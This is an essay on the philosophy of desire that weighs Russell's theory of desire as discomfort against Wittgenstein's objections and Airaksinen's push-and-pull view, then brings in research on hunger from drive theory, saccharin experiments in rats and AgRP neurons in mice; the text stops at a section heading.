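# Whether desire contains a non-cognitive push, and what this means for belief-desire models of agents

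## Beliefs, desires, and the difference between being pushed and being attracted

The belief-desire model, the standard philosophical account of why people act, explains an action by what the agent wanted and her belief that the action would help bring it about. Philosophers associate the model with David Hume, and the main economic models of decision making rest on the same picture. The model leaves open what wanting is. A person may be attracted to a thing because it strikes her as good. She may also want it because a state such as hunger or pain pushes her towards it, largely regardless of what she thinks of it. Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), built his whole theory of desire on cases of hunger and pain and defined desire as a kind of discomfort. Timo Airaksinen's *Vagaries of Desire* (2019) returns to Russell's theory and argues that a complete account of desire needs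 both the attraction and the push.

### The belief-desire model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the running example of Nora, who wants tea. Suppose she gets up and fills the kettle. According to the belief-desire model, she does so because she wants to drink tea and believes that boiling water will help her get some. Both the desire and the belief are necessary. If she wanted tea but believed that the tin was empty, she would go to the shop or do without. If she knew how to make tea but didn't want any, she would stay in her chair. Her desire explains why she acts at all, given which her beliefs explain what she does.

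Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit, an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. If Nora believes that there is tea in the tin and the tin is empty, her belief is at fault and she ought to revise it. If she wants tea and has none, her desire is not at fault, but it stays unsatisfied until the world changes to match it. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, say that it would be inappropriate to change the world to save a belief, and wrong to drop a desire simply because it is frustrated. Philosophers also commonly compare beliefs to statements, which the facts make true or false, and desires to commands, which people fulfil by changing the facts.

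Philosophers disagree about what the comparison literally means. On a normative reading, beliefs ought to conform to the world, and the world ought to conform to desires. On a causal reading, the world tends to produce beliefs that match it, while desires tend to produce a world that matches them. Airaksinen doubts that the direction runs only one way. Someone who wants only one ice cream because she believes a second would be too much has already shaped her desire to fit the world, and Airaksinen thinks any sensible adult does this constantly. He is surely right that beliefs limit which desires people keep. But this does not make an unsatisfied desire mistaken in the way a false belief is, and the following sections need only that contrast.

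### What the word "desire" covers

Nora wants tea. She fills the kettle, finds the thought of tea pleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea would be a good idea. If she has to wait, she feels an urge to get up and make some. Three of these are serious candidates for what people mean by "desire": a disposition to act, finding something good, and a felt urge.

An urge, a disposition to act, and a judgment that something would be good usually occur together, which is why the word "desire" can cover all of them without causing trouble, but they can also occur separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months before he gets them but feels no urge for most of that time. Dennis Stampe, a philosopher of mind, described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and who becomes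 so nervous that he tends to serve that way. He has the disposition, but we wouldn't say that he wants to double-fault. A person may also judge that something would be good without feeling any motivation to bring it about.

Much of the literature avoids the ambiguity. Philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any mental state that motivates, according to *Desire and Motivation*, part of the PhilPapers online index. Lauria and Deonna regard the idea that desire is motivation as the main dogma of the subject, which most writers assume and few defend. They use John McDowell's term for it, the "hydraulic" view, on which desire is simply what moves someone to act.

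The main families of theory differ over which feature is essential:

- On action-based theories, which are the most widely held, to desire tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to get one tea.
- On pleasure-based theories, it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that one has tea and displeasure when it seems that one does not.
- On good-based theories, it is to believe that having tea is good, or for tea to appear good in something like the way that a face appears familiar.
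- On learning-based theories, it is to use the representation of having tea to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process by which rewards shape later behaviour.

Each family of theories faces objections. Action-based theories have trouble with a person who desires never to have been born, since no action could serve that desire. Critics of pleasure-based theories object that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, so it cannot be the wanting itself. Good-based theories have trouble with rats, which seem to want to get away from cats, though it is doubtful that they represent anything as good. The learning-based theory, which Timothy Schroeder developed from neuroscience, has the odd consequence that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires if it could learn in the right way. For reasons like these, some philosophers stop looking for a single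 essential feature and count a state as a desire if it has enough of the usual features.

Choosing between these families would not by itself settle whether desire contains a push. Even the action-based theory, which looks the most favourable to a push, implies only that Nora is disposed to make tea and doesn't explain where the disposition comes from. She might have it because tea seems good to her on a cold afternoon, or because her body is used to six cups a day and she has missed the last two.

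### Push and pull

Airaksinen writes that a starving person eats anything, while a gourmet does not even want to be hungry, because he wants to enjoy his meal. If the two sat at the same table, the starving man would take whatever was nearest, whether bread or soup, and asking him what was so good about it would seem beside the point. The gourmet would read the menu, remember what the kitchen does well, and choose the turbot. He could say what appeals to him about it, and if it had run out, he might prefer to eat nothing.

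The push is the part of a desire that moves an agent independently of reasons and of seeing the object as good. The pull is the attraction an object has for an agent who finds it desirable. A drive is a bodily or psychological state that produces a push, and hunger is the usual example. A starving man's desire for food is drive-based because it comes from a drive, and reasons at most limit how he satisfies it. A gourmet's desire for a dish is reason-based because it comes from features of the dish that make it seem worth having.

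Reasons can still limit drive-based desires. Even a very hungry person may refuse food that disgusts him, and Airaksinen grants that the food's repulsiveness can stop a drive from producing a desire to eat it. He describes reasons in such cases as side-constraints, which rule out some objects but are not the source of the desire. A push is a *part* of a desire, whereas "drive-based" describes a whole desire by its source. The gourmet's wish for turbot may therefore be reason-based and still contain a push. Airaksinen thinks something similar is true of reason-based desires generally, and much of what follows depends on whether he is right.

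Thomas Nagel drew a closely related distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Some desires, he wrote, simply "assail us", as appetites and certain emotions do. He called these unmotivated, meaning that no earlier thought or desire of the person's led to them, though they may be extremely powerful. He called desires motivated when a person reaches them by decision and after deliberation. Adrian Piper explains the difference with hunger and shopping in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Lack of food causes hunger, but the hungry person did not arrive at it from anything she believed or wanted. Her desire to go shopping came from a pang of hunger and the belief that there was nothing in the house.

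The shopping case also shows that Nagel's distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires does not quite match the distinction between reason-based and drive-based desires. The desire to go shopping is motivated in his sense, because a belief helped to produce it, yet hunger lies behind it. Nagel saw this, but he did not think that an unmotivated desire lies behind every motivated one. Suppose that the prospect of being happy next year leads someone to save money now. On Nagel's view, we can say that she desires her future happiness merely because she acted for the sake of it. The desire need not be a further cause alongside her belief that saving will help.

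Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, calls a desire of this thin sort a conceptual shadow, and argues that Nagel's reasoning proves far less than his admirers suppose. The fact that we may always ascribe a desire to someone who acts for an end does not show that the desire plays no part in causing the action. Pigden concludes that Nagel has at most refuted one poor argument for the Humean view. That seems correct, and it leaves open whether desire contains a push. Nagel's argument is not evidence against a push, and our ability to describe any agent as wanting what she pursues is not evidence for one, so we have to look at cases to decide.

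The philosopher Eric Marcus has more recently drawn a similar division between desires tied to appetite and pleasure and desires tied to judgements of what is good, which he treats as distinct sources of motivation. He starts with how people know about each kind. A person can often find out whether she wants to visit a friend by considering whether the visit would be worth making, but she cannot find out whether she is hungry by considering the merits of food.

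### What "non-cognitive" claims

A state is cognitive if it can be correct or incorrect about how things are, as beliefs and judgements can. Calling the push non-cognitive means that it can't be correct or incorrect in this way. If a man who has just eaten a large dinner believes that his body needs food, his belief is false, but if he merely feels an impulse to go back to the refrigerator, the impulse can't be false.

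Most defenders of the belief-desire model already agree that a desire is not a belief, but this does not commit them to the claim that desire contains a push. Daniel Friedrich, a contributor to Lauria and Deonna's collection, holds that desire is not a cognitive state but is still entirely a way of evaluating things. On his account, to want coffee is to represent having coffee as good by way of a feeling that one needs it. Someone who agrees with Friedrich can accept everything about direction of fit and still deny that any part of desire moves people independently of what seems good to them. The claim that desire contains a push is therefore stronger than the claim that desire is not a belief, and it needs its own support.

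The claim is otherwise modest, since it allows that the agent may not feel the push and that beliefs may cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person whose desire for a new inkstand makes him move clumsily and break the one he has, with no effect on his thoughts or feelings. Beliefs cause the push when someone who believes that a colleague has cheated her becomes angry, and the anger presses her to get even. This pressure is distinct from the belief, which may be true or false, and it can persist after she has decided that revenge would be foolish.

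### Three questions

It is less obvious that desire involves a push than the example of the starving man suggests. A sceptic can say that bread looks overwhelmingly good to a person who has not eaten for days, so he too is attracted to the food, only less selectively than the gourmet.

Even if hunger or pain does push us, other desires may not. Philosophers distinguish positive desire, wanting to get something, from negative desire or aversion, wanting to avoid or escape something. Pain is the clearest example of a force that bypasses reasoning, and it belongs with aversion. Airaksinen maintains that positive and negative desire must have the same structure, and therefore that wanting a good thing also involves a push. One could accept that pain pushes us but reject this inference.

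People recognise many more things as desirable than they ever want. An actual desire is one that the person really has and is ready to invest in. Airaksinen holds that a push must join the attraction to make a desire actual. He allows that the push could be explained cognitively, by the agent's beliefs, or naturalistically, by background conditions such as deprivation.

Decision theorists usually describe an agent by her preferences among outcomes and by how likely she thinks each outcome is, given what she does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that one can calculate the strength of a minimally rational person's preferences from enough of her preferences between pairs of options. On this approach, an agent's preferences determine how strong her desires are. Yet readiness to act seems to vary even when preferences stay the same. In another example from the Stanford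 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who wants a child called Cecilia to do well will do more for her when he is wide awake and in good spirits than when he is sleepy or low, though he does not seem to care any less about her welfare at those times. If desires contain a push whose force depends on such conditions, a model that includes all his goals and beliefs accurately could still give the wrong prediction of what he will do.

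## An itch and a headache: Russell's theory that desire begins in discomfort

In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell argued that discomfort comes first and moves the person directly, and that a thought of what would relieve it comes later, if at all. People usually suppose that wanting comes first. On that view, a farmer pictures rain, feels a desire towards that picture, and becomes uneasy because the sky stays clear. Russell admitted that logic alone could not refute the ordinary view. He hoped instead to collect facts that would make it look less and less simple, and so easier to abandon.

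Commentators disagree about whose view Russell was attacking. Anthony Kenny thought it was Hume's, and David Pears thought it was Russell's own view from 1918. Najjar, in *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"*, rejects both suggestions. He thinks it may be the view of the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, for whom every mental state is conscious and directed at an object, or else a straw man that Russell set up to make way for his own theory. Either way, Russell rejected the idea that a desire has its object built into it from the start.

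Russell drew his evidence from psychoanalysis and from animal behaviour. Psychoanalysts had described patients who said they wanted one thing while acting in ways that brought about another. Russell thought that ordinary people do this too. In his view, we have an impulse to hurt those we hate, so we come to believe that they are wicked and that punishment will reform them. He thought this explained why criminal law had always been harsher than a real wish to reform criminals would have made it. A bird that builds a nest for the first time can hardly be acting on a thought of the chicks it will raise. Russell concluded that it has an impulse to each act as the time for it comes, "an impulsion from behind, not an attraction from the future". The bird's behaviour shows that a creature can act as if it had a goal without thinking of one, but Russell needed the same explanation to work for Nora,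 and the bird is no evidence that she has no thought of tea when she fills the kettle.

### From an itch to rest

Russell's main example was hunger, but Airaksinen illustrates the theory with an itch, which is simpler. Suppose a woman is reading and her forearm begins to itch. She shifts in her chair and rubs the arm against her side, which doesn't help, and then scratches it with her other hand. The itch fades, and she stops scratching and reads on. Afterwards, she might not know that she had scratched. Russell noticed that people eat this way while they talk or read, and stop when they are full, just as they would if they were paying attention. He compared consciousness to a wise parent who only tells the children to do what they would have done anyway.

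Russell called a sequence of this kind a behaviour-cycle, which he defined as a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. The *purpose* of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally by bringing a period of rest, or "quiescence". An animal *desires* the purpose for as long as the cycle is under way. The woman therefore desires a scratch from the moment she shifts in her chair until the itch fades, whether or not she has thought of scratching. At the end of the lecture, Russell identified the desire more exactly as the uncomfortable event that starts the cycle. This event is a desire for the state of affairs that brings rest, so the itch is itself a desire for a scratch.

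Russell knew that his theory required very little for something to count as having a desire. A river keeps moving until it reaches the sea, and he thought the only reason we don't say it desires the sea is that physics explains how water moves. If we knew more about animal chemistry, we might stop attributing desires to animals too. Earlier in the book, he called desire "a convenient fiction", comparable to force in mechanics, for describing certain laws of behaviour briefly.

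Russell also had to define discomfort. The neurologist Henry Head had distinguished it from pain, which he treated as a sensation like heat or cold. Tickling the sole of someone's foot, for example, causes discomfort without necessarily causing pain. Russell inferred that discomfort is a property of sensations and not a separate sensation. He saw no way to decide whether this property was a felt quality or only a tendency to have certain effects, so he defined it by its effects, which nobody disputed. A sensation or other mental event is uncomfortable if it stimulates movements that tend to bring about a change that ends it. It is pleasant if it stimulates no movement, or only movements that tend to prolong it.

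Russell used these definitions to divide conscious desire into two parts. One is a belief about what we want. The other, which he called the primitive non-cognitive element, "seems to be a push, not a pull, an impulsion away from the actual". He thought that discomfort pushes a hungry animal to its food, even though the animal seems to have had the food in mind throughout. Once people learn from experience what will relieve a discomfort, feeling it also brings the remedy to mind, but Russell maintained that the discomfort "remains the prime mover".

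In Russell's theory, discomfort gives a desire its force and also determines its object, which is whatever would end the discomfort. Most of the theory's problems come from using discomfort to determine the object.

### The headache patient

Russell calls a desire conscious when the person also has a true belief about what will bring rest, and unconscious otherwise. He thought that people are seldom wrong about hunger, because the experience is common and simple, but that people with little sexual experience are often wrong about what they want.

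Airaksinen tests this with a man who has a terrible headache. A brain tumour is causing it and only surgery would help, but he believes that a healer can cure him by dancing around his bed, so he sends for the healer. We would ordinarily say that he wants the dance because he wants the headache to stop and believes the dance will stop it. Russell must apparently say that the headache is a desire for whatever would end it, in this case an operation, and that the desire is unconscious because the man has no true belief about the operation. On this view, he desires something that he may never have heard of and might refuse if a surgeon offered it, and he is wrong about his own desire when he says that he wants the healer to dance.

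Airaksinen also suggests that, for Russell, the patient unconsciously desires to give the healer money, since that is what his actions bring about. This seems to be a misreading, because Russell tied desire to what ends the discomfort, and paying the healer does not relieve the headache. But the case is confusing because Russell's definitions give different answers. An operation cannot be the purpose of the behaviour-cycle under his first definition, since sending for a healer has no tendency to bring one about. Airaksinen points out that the dance might make the patient feel better simply because he hoped it would. If he then fell asleep, the cycle would have ended in rest. The dance would then be what he had desired, so what he wanted in the afternoon would depend on how he felt that night.

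The best reply open to Russell uses his idea of a secondary desire. He observed that when people believe they want something, the belief often produces a real desire for it. If the belief is a false judgement about what they already want, their primary desire, then the new desire is secondary. In his example, a man whose lover has jilted him wants revenge, but he is too vain to admit how much she has hurt him and thinks himself too civilised for revenge. He feels an aimless restlessness and decides that he wants to go round the world. This false judgement produces a real desire to travel, and he sets sail. He finds the East disappointing until he hears that someone has jilted her in turn, and then the tropical islands delight him. A secondary desire can move a person to act, but getting what he wants does not fully satisfy him, because the primary desire is still there.

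The patient's wish for the dance could be secondary in this sense. Russell could then agree that the patient really wants the dance, and could explain why it leaves him restless. But Russell would still have to say that the patient has a primary desire for surgery. On the belief-desire model, that second desire is unnecessary, because the patient wants relief and is wrong about how to get it. A doctor who corrected this belief would change the patient's mind about the healer without having to discover any new desire in him.

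### A punch in the stomach

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the main objection in his *Philosophical Remarks*. If I want to eat an apple and someone punches me in the stomach, so that I lose my appetite, then on a theory like Russell's the punch is what I originally wanted. Wittgenstein made the point again in the *Blue Book*, observing that if "wishing" meant what Russell took it to mean, nobody could say "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me", though people sometimes do.

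Kenny developed the objection in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963). It applies to Russell's basic idea, not just to one careless definition. Something other than what a person craved can end her craving, and she may stay restless even after getting what she craved. On Russell's theory, we can't know what a person wanted until we see what calms her, but someone who wants an apple already wants it, even if she never gets one.

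Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, adds the puzzle that Russell had used nearly the same argument himself. William James had proposed that a person's idea of his dog counts as knowledge of the dog if it leads through a chain of experiences to a jumping, barking, hairy body. In 1913 Russell replied with a counterexample. He wants to be with his dog and sets out for the next street, hoping to find it there, but on the way he falls into a coal-cellar into which the dog has also fallen. He has found the dog, but nobody would say that he knew where it was. To exclude such cases, James would have to distinguish the results a person intends from those that merely happen, which would require a theory of desire.

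Eight years later Russell published a theory of desire that lacked the same distinction. Griffin changes the story so that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so on his theory Russell seems to have wanted to fall into a coal-cellar. Russell's notes from 1918 discuss knowledge and desire together, so he had not simply forgotten an argument from another subject. Griffin's best guess is that Russell thought the qualifications in his definition protected him from this objection. A behaviour-cycle *tends* to cause its result, but an accident or another cycle may interrupt it, so a punch or a fall would be an interruption and not a purpose.

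Griffin argues that these qualifications do not help. Searches for dogs do not tend to end in coal-cellars, but we can say so only because we already know which behaviour counts as searching for a dog. Russell has to identify these searches by how they tend to end, so he would need to know the tendency before he could collect the cases that show it. The appeal to tendencies also fails where people regularly fail to get what they want. If a police force hardly ever catches a criminal, its efforts tend to end with the criminal's escape, and the theory implies that the police desire the escape. Similarly, alchemists' efforts never tended to end in finding the elixir of life, so the theory implies that they did not desire it.

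Accidents are no easier to identify. Russell defined an accident as the intervention of purely physical laws, as when an animal falls from a cliff and its body moves much as a dead one would. But a bungee jumper also falls much as a corpse would, and she jumps on purpose. If a bottle slips from a man's fingers, we call it an accident because we know he was trying to drink. An observer who could only watch his movements could not tell the slip from a deliberate drop.

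Russell's qualification that another behaviour-cycle may interrupt the first causes the most trouble. A man goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none left, and eats an apple. Until the last moment, he moves just as he would if he had wanted an apple all along. Kenny thought that this qualification made the definition "wholly unusable", because we would have to identify the second cycle before the first, and so on without end. Griffin finds the regress argument too strong, since we would need to know only where the second cycle starts, but he doubts that Russell could tell us even that. Russell might say that a new discomfort marks the start of a new cycle. But then wanting a banana and wanting an apple would have to be recognisably different uncomfortable feelings, which Griffin calls "frankly incredible".

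*A Study of Russell's Theory of Desire* (1986), a University of Toronto dissertation, defends Russell against the charge of circularity and argues that his critics have ignored his neutral monism, the doctrine that mind and matter are made of the same basic stuff. Griffin considers the most obvious way the doctrine could help. Russell allowed for psychological causal laws as well as physical ones, so perhaps these laws join a series of movements into one cycle, which ends when the causal chain breaks. But a couple may have dinner, flirt, go home, have sex, smoke a cigarette and fall asleep, with each step causing the next. The chain has no break, and smoking is the last thing they do before they rest, so the causal account doesn't rule out smoking as the purpose of the evening.

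### Getting what one wants and being satisfied

Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, thinks that Russell confused several ways a desire can end. An event *fulfils* a desire if it makes true what the person wanted to be true. It *satisfies* the desire if it relieves the discomfort behind it and leaves her content. Annie, who wants a ham sandwich, may eat one and still be hungry, or may find that a cheese sandwich satisfies her better than ham would have. A desire can also just cease, as when she gives up on lunch. The punch makes the wish for an apple cease without fulfilling or satisfying it.

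Baumann believes that Russell could use these distinctions to repair part of his theory. Russell could count relief or pleasure as satisfaction only when it results from the person's own behaviour and discomfort caused that behaviour. This would exclude the punch, as well as the happiness of someone who drinks her coffee without knowing that a friend has put a drug in it. Baumann allows that Russell's requirement of pleasure at the end of the cycle may already exclude some such cases.

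He does not think that Russell can repair the account of what a desire is for. People have to find out what relieves a given discomfort, because that is a matter of cause and effect. But no one needs to discover that a wish for an apple is for an apple, since a wish for something else would have been a different wish. Practical reasoning depends on what a desire is for. If Annie wants a ham sandwich and believes that the shop next door sells them, it makes sense for her to go there. Even if the ham sandwich is also the cheapest thing in the shop, it doesn't follow that she wants the cheapest thing in the shop. A theory that mentions only her discomfort, her movements and her later contentment cannot distinguish these two desires.

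Baumann's terms also describe the man with the headache better. The dance would fulfil his desire without satisfying it, and the operation would satisfy him although he does not want it. Russell was right that the man needs something he does not know about, but wrong to call it the object of the man's desire.

Baumann nonetheless thinks Russell and Wittgenstein could have agreed that a rational person who believes she has a desire will also believe that fulfilling it would be at least somewhat satisfying. It is odd to say "I want to eat an apple, but that won't satisfy me in any way". If she becomes convinced that fulfilling the desire wouldn't satisfy her at all, she ought to give it up. An addict who judges that another dose will on balance leave him dissatisfied, but wants it anyway, is irrational by this standard. Desire and satisfaction are therefore connected through what rational people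 believe about their own desires.

This seems right about apples, but less obviously right about a woman who wants her children to live in peace after her death, since she knows she will not be there to feel satisfied. And where the connection holds, it holds between two beliefs. We can use it to predict what a sensible person who wants an apple will expect from it, but her wish is already for an apple before she expects anything from it.

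### Wants without discomfort

Airaksinen compares Russell's theory with an earlier one that the British idealist F. H. Bradley offered in *Ethical Studies* (1876). For Bradley, a person who desires something feels affirmed in the idea of having it and feels "void and negated" without it, and the tension between these feelings produces movement. The punch example does not count against this theory, because the idea of the apple is part of the desire from the beginning and determines what the desire is for. Bradley agrees with Russell only that an unpleasant state supplies the force.

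The idea that desire begins in discomfort fits some desires well. A man who wants to be a good father may well feel void and negated as long as he believes he is a bad one. But Airaksinen finds it hard to believe that anyone feels this way for want of an ice cream. Someone may want a beer, suspect that it would be a bad idea, and not mind being without it, though the thought of it remains tempting. He adds that not having a thing troubles only those who want it. A person who does not care about money can lack it comfortably, even if she agrees that it is desirable. If we say that someone wants money because she feels its lack, we have to explain why she feels the lack, and the natural explanation is that she wants money.

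Russell has a reply that Bradley lacks. Because he defined discomfort by its effects, he need not claim that a woman who passes an ice-cream van feels bad. He allowed that any mental event, including an image or a belief, may start a behaviour-cycle, and that the sight of a particular piece of food can raise a desire for that piece. If the sight of the van sets her moving and she does not stop until she has eaten, the sight has the property he called discomfort, however cheerful she is. But this reply removes his contrast between push and pull, since a delicious prospect that draws her across the street would now count as a discomfort that pushes her. If discomfort is whatever starts a behaviour-cycle, the theory no longer rules out attraction as something that can move people. Russell could rule it out again by taking discomfort to mean a bad feeling, but the theory would then be false about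 the ice cream.

Airaksinen also asks why a person who finds it painful to think about not having a car wouldn't just stop thinking about cars, which would be much easier than earning the money for one. Discomfort could push her away from the thought just as well as towards buying a car. Russell's definitions also have the odd result that if forgetting about cars gives her rest, then forgetting about them is what she desired. Airaksinen concludes that the theory may apply only to discomforts that people cannot forget, avoid or ignore. Even some of these do not lead people to seek relief. For example, a person who has done wrong may accept the pangs of conscience as a punishment she deserves.

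Some desires also begin pleasantly. Airaksinen mentions artists, who don't have to wait for an ache before they start work, and his own eagerness to get back to some arcane problem in the history of philosophy. Russell later described such a desire himself. In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), he too contrasted the gourmet with a hungry man. He wrote that a well-fed gourmet desires the pleasure to be had from food, and he called this desire a product of "cookery, memory, and imagination". Since the gourmet isn't hungry, it is hard to say what discomfort he would be moving away from.

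Even when discomfort is present, it need not have come first. Airaksinen imagines having plenty of wine at home and wanting more. He tells himself this is foolish, but his frustration persists, he thinks, because the idea of more wine seems so attractive. Here the attraction explains the discomfort, which is the order Russell set out to reverse.

An itch is different because the woman's discomfort does not come from finding scratching attractive, and she may not be able to end it by thinking about something else. The worse the itch gets, the harder she scratches and the sooner she puts her book down. Wittgenstein showed that we cannot infer what a person wanted from what brought her to rest, but discomfort may still have made her want it so badly. The same is true of the man with the headache. He sends for a healer rather than a surgeon because of his belief in the dance, but his pain explains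 why he sends at midnight and pays whatever the healer asks, whether it moves him directly or by making relief look so good.

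## Hunger: what a bodily drive explains and what it leaves open

Hunger is Airaksinen's main example of a desire that background conditions explain. Going without food causes a bodily state. The person has learned how to get out of that state, believes that eating will help, and eats. Airaksinen also counts hunger among the painful desires, which people satisfy to get rid of them and are sorry to see return.

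So far this matches Russell's cycle of discomfort, movement and rest, but Airaksinen thinks it leaves out the choice of food. Suppose a very hungry traveller reaches an inn where the only food is a stew that turns her stomach. On his account, she has the drive but doesn't yet want any food available to her, though she may eat the stew if her hunger grows. A drive is necessary for the desire and explains its urgency, but it can't select the object. A person wants a particular food because that food attracts her.

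There are two ways to explain why she eats the stew. Hunger may have pushed her so hard that she ate it while still finding it disgusting. Airaksinen needs this explanation because he holds that a desire's strength depends on the push, not on how attractive its object is. Or the stew may have begun to smell good to her, as a sceptic would say of the starving man's bread. Watching people doesn't easily show which explanation is right, because hungry people usually both eat more and enjoy their food more.

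### Drive reduction

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, gave the push theory a form that experiments could test in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). In his theory, a biological need such as a lack of food produces a drive, which energises whatever the animal is already inclined to do. Habits, which Hull understood as learned connections between a stimulus and a response, direct the behaviour. A connection grows stronger each time the need falls shortly after the response.

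A hungry rat in a box with a lever sniffs, climbs the walls and eventually leans on the lever by accident, and a food pellet drops. On Hull's account, eating the pellet lowers the need, which strengthens the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it. When the rat is next hungry, it presses sooner. It never has to think of the food or find it attractive. Hull could also explain how a rat learns to turn left for food when it is hungry and right for water when it is thirsty. Hunger and thirst produce different internal sensations, and each can become connected to its own turn.

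Hull and Airaksinen agree that a drive supplies force and that something else supplies direction. For Hull, the direction comes from habit, and attraction plays no part. His theory also predicts that nothing should reward an animal unless it lowers a need or the animal has learned to associate it with relief. Russell's theory does not clearly make this prediction.

### Rats that worked for saccharin

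Saccharin is sweet, but it passes through the body unchanged and supplies no energy, so it can't make up for a lack of food. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would work for it anyway. Other experimenters found that animals would run mazes and press bars for saccharin, and would drink more saccharin solution than plain water.

Hull's supporters could reply that sweetness was one of the learned rewards. A young rat's milk is both sweet and nourishing, so the rat might come to value sweetness because it had always accompanied relief from hunger. But a learned reward should lose its power once the relief stops coming, just as a rat gives up on a lever that no longer delivers pellets. Hungry rats did not give up on saccharin, and Sheffield and Roby concluded that the taste was rewarding in itself. Some researchers wondered whether saccharin had an unnoticed effect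 on the body. That is possible, but a theory that relies on an unknown effect that relieves hunger without supplying energy would already differ from Hull's.

A 1967 experiment by Elliot Valenstein is even harder for Hull's theory to explain. Well-fed rats preferred a glucose solution, which contains energy, to a saccharin solution. During 30 days of restricted food, rats preferred the saccharin to a weak glucose solution. If a drink were rewarding because it relieved a need, the hungry rats should have chosen glucose. Valenstein warned that the preference could lead to avoidable starvation, although he noted that the result did not always occur.

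Nourishment still affects which foods animals prefer and how hard they work for them. *Ingestive Classics* (Sclafani, 2016) describes an experiment that Garvin Holman published in 1968. Hungry rats drank a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes, and Holman then infused liquid food directly into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer the flavour that preceded the infusion, even though they had never tasted the food. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found that taste alone makes animals prefer a solution and drink more of it, but is a much weaker reward than taste with nutrition. Animals worked harder over time for sucrose, but not for a sweet taste without calories.

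Hull was therefore right that nourishment rewards animals, but wrong that only the relief of a need can do so. Sheffield and Roby's saccharin experiment shows that hungry rats could keep working for something that did nothing about their lack of food. It does not show that hunger had no push, since hunger may well have helped to get the rats moving.

### Hunger as a change in what attracts

Hull himself added an incentive factor to his theory in the early 1950s, so that the reward could affect how hard an animal worked for it. Over the following decades, psychologists such as Robert Bolles, Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates treated the reward as the main source of motivation. According to incentive theories, food and signs of food attract an animal, and hunger strengthens the attraction. A rat that smells cheese goes towards the smell, and goes faster the longer it has been without food.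 These theories also resolve the puzzle about saccharin, because a sweet taste can attract a rat whether or not it nourishes.

Incentive theories can also easily explain why people eat when they aren't hungry. Airaksinen traces the gourmet's push to a complicated set of personal and social beliefs, for example that people in his position are supposed to eat fine food and that he will be able to boast about it. An incentive theorist can say more simply that the food attracts the gourmet.

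Incentive theories therefore support the sceptic's view of the traveller and her stew. Starving an animal is a poor way to test them against the push theory, because starvation makes the animal both uncomfortable and more responsive to food. A better test would turn on the brain's hunger signal in a well-fed animal and control exactly when the signal starts and stops.

### Turning hunger on and off

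Neuroscientists can now increase or reduce how much a mouse eats by controlling its AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, that are named after the agouti-related protein they release. Going without food makes these neurons active. Activating them makes a mouse that has eaten its fill eat voraciously, and silencing them makes even a hungry mouse eat little. The usual method is optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that an optical fibre in the brain can switch them on.

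Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, tested whether the activity of these cells is unpleasant, judging by what mice avoid. Mice came to avoid flavours and places they had experienced while the cells were active. The researchers also restricted food until mice weighed 85 to 90 per cent of their normal weight, then silenced the cells with a drug that the cells had been modified to respond to. These mice came to prefer the flavour they ate while the cells were silent. The preference shifted most in the mice whose eating the drug reduced most.

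The second result supports a revised version of Hull's theory. The drug gave the mice no energy, so they still needed food, but turning off the signal of that need was enough to make a flavour rewarding. Relief can therefore teach an animal what to prefer, even if it is not the only thing that can. The "teaching signal" in the title refers to the unpleasantness of hunger, because an animal learns to value whatever it meets as that unpleasantness fades.

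But the same researchers found that mice did not learn to press a lever that turned the cells off. If the unpleasantness pushed a mouse towards whatever would end it, as an itch makes a person scratch, mice should press such a lever often.

### The signal fades before the meal

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (2015), Chen, Lin and colleagues made the push theory's problem more specific by recording the cells while mice found and ate food. They gave the cells a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the light through an optical fibre. After a night without food, ten mice each received a pellet of ordinary chow. The signal began to fall at once and was 37 per cent lower after five minutes. Video showed that 96 per cent of the fall happened before the first bite.

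The cells responded specifically to food and to how tasty it was. A rubber stopper about the size of a pellet had almost no effect. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54 per cent in fasted mice, and also lowered it in well-fed mice, which did not respond to chow. When hungry mice could see and smell peanut butter in a container but not eat it, the signal still fell by 39 per cent within two minutes. When the researchers let a mouse find chow and then took it away, the signal recovered over several minutes. Chen and colleagues concluded that the cells anticipate what a meal will do for the body.

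More recent work has found that the signs of food also act on other cells that discourage eating. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) reports that food odours activate a group of neurons in the medial septum, a region near the front of the brain. Mice eat less when researchers activate these neurons artificially, so smelling food begins to produce some of the effects of eating it.

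If the unpleasant signal pushed a mouse to eat, the push would weaken just as the mouse reached the food. On Russell's definition, we might even have to say that the mouse had wanted to find food and not to eat it. Yet a hungry mouse that finds a pellet eats it, and artificially activating the same cells makes a full mouse eat. Some activity remains after food appears and might conceivably keep the mouse eating. But when Chen and colleagues recorded these cells in mice drinking liquid food, activity fell just before each bout of drinking and then levelled off, which we would not expect if the cells directly drove each mouthful.

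### How a fading signal could lead to a meal

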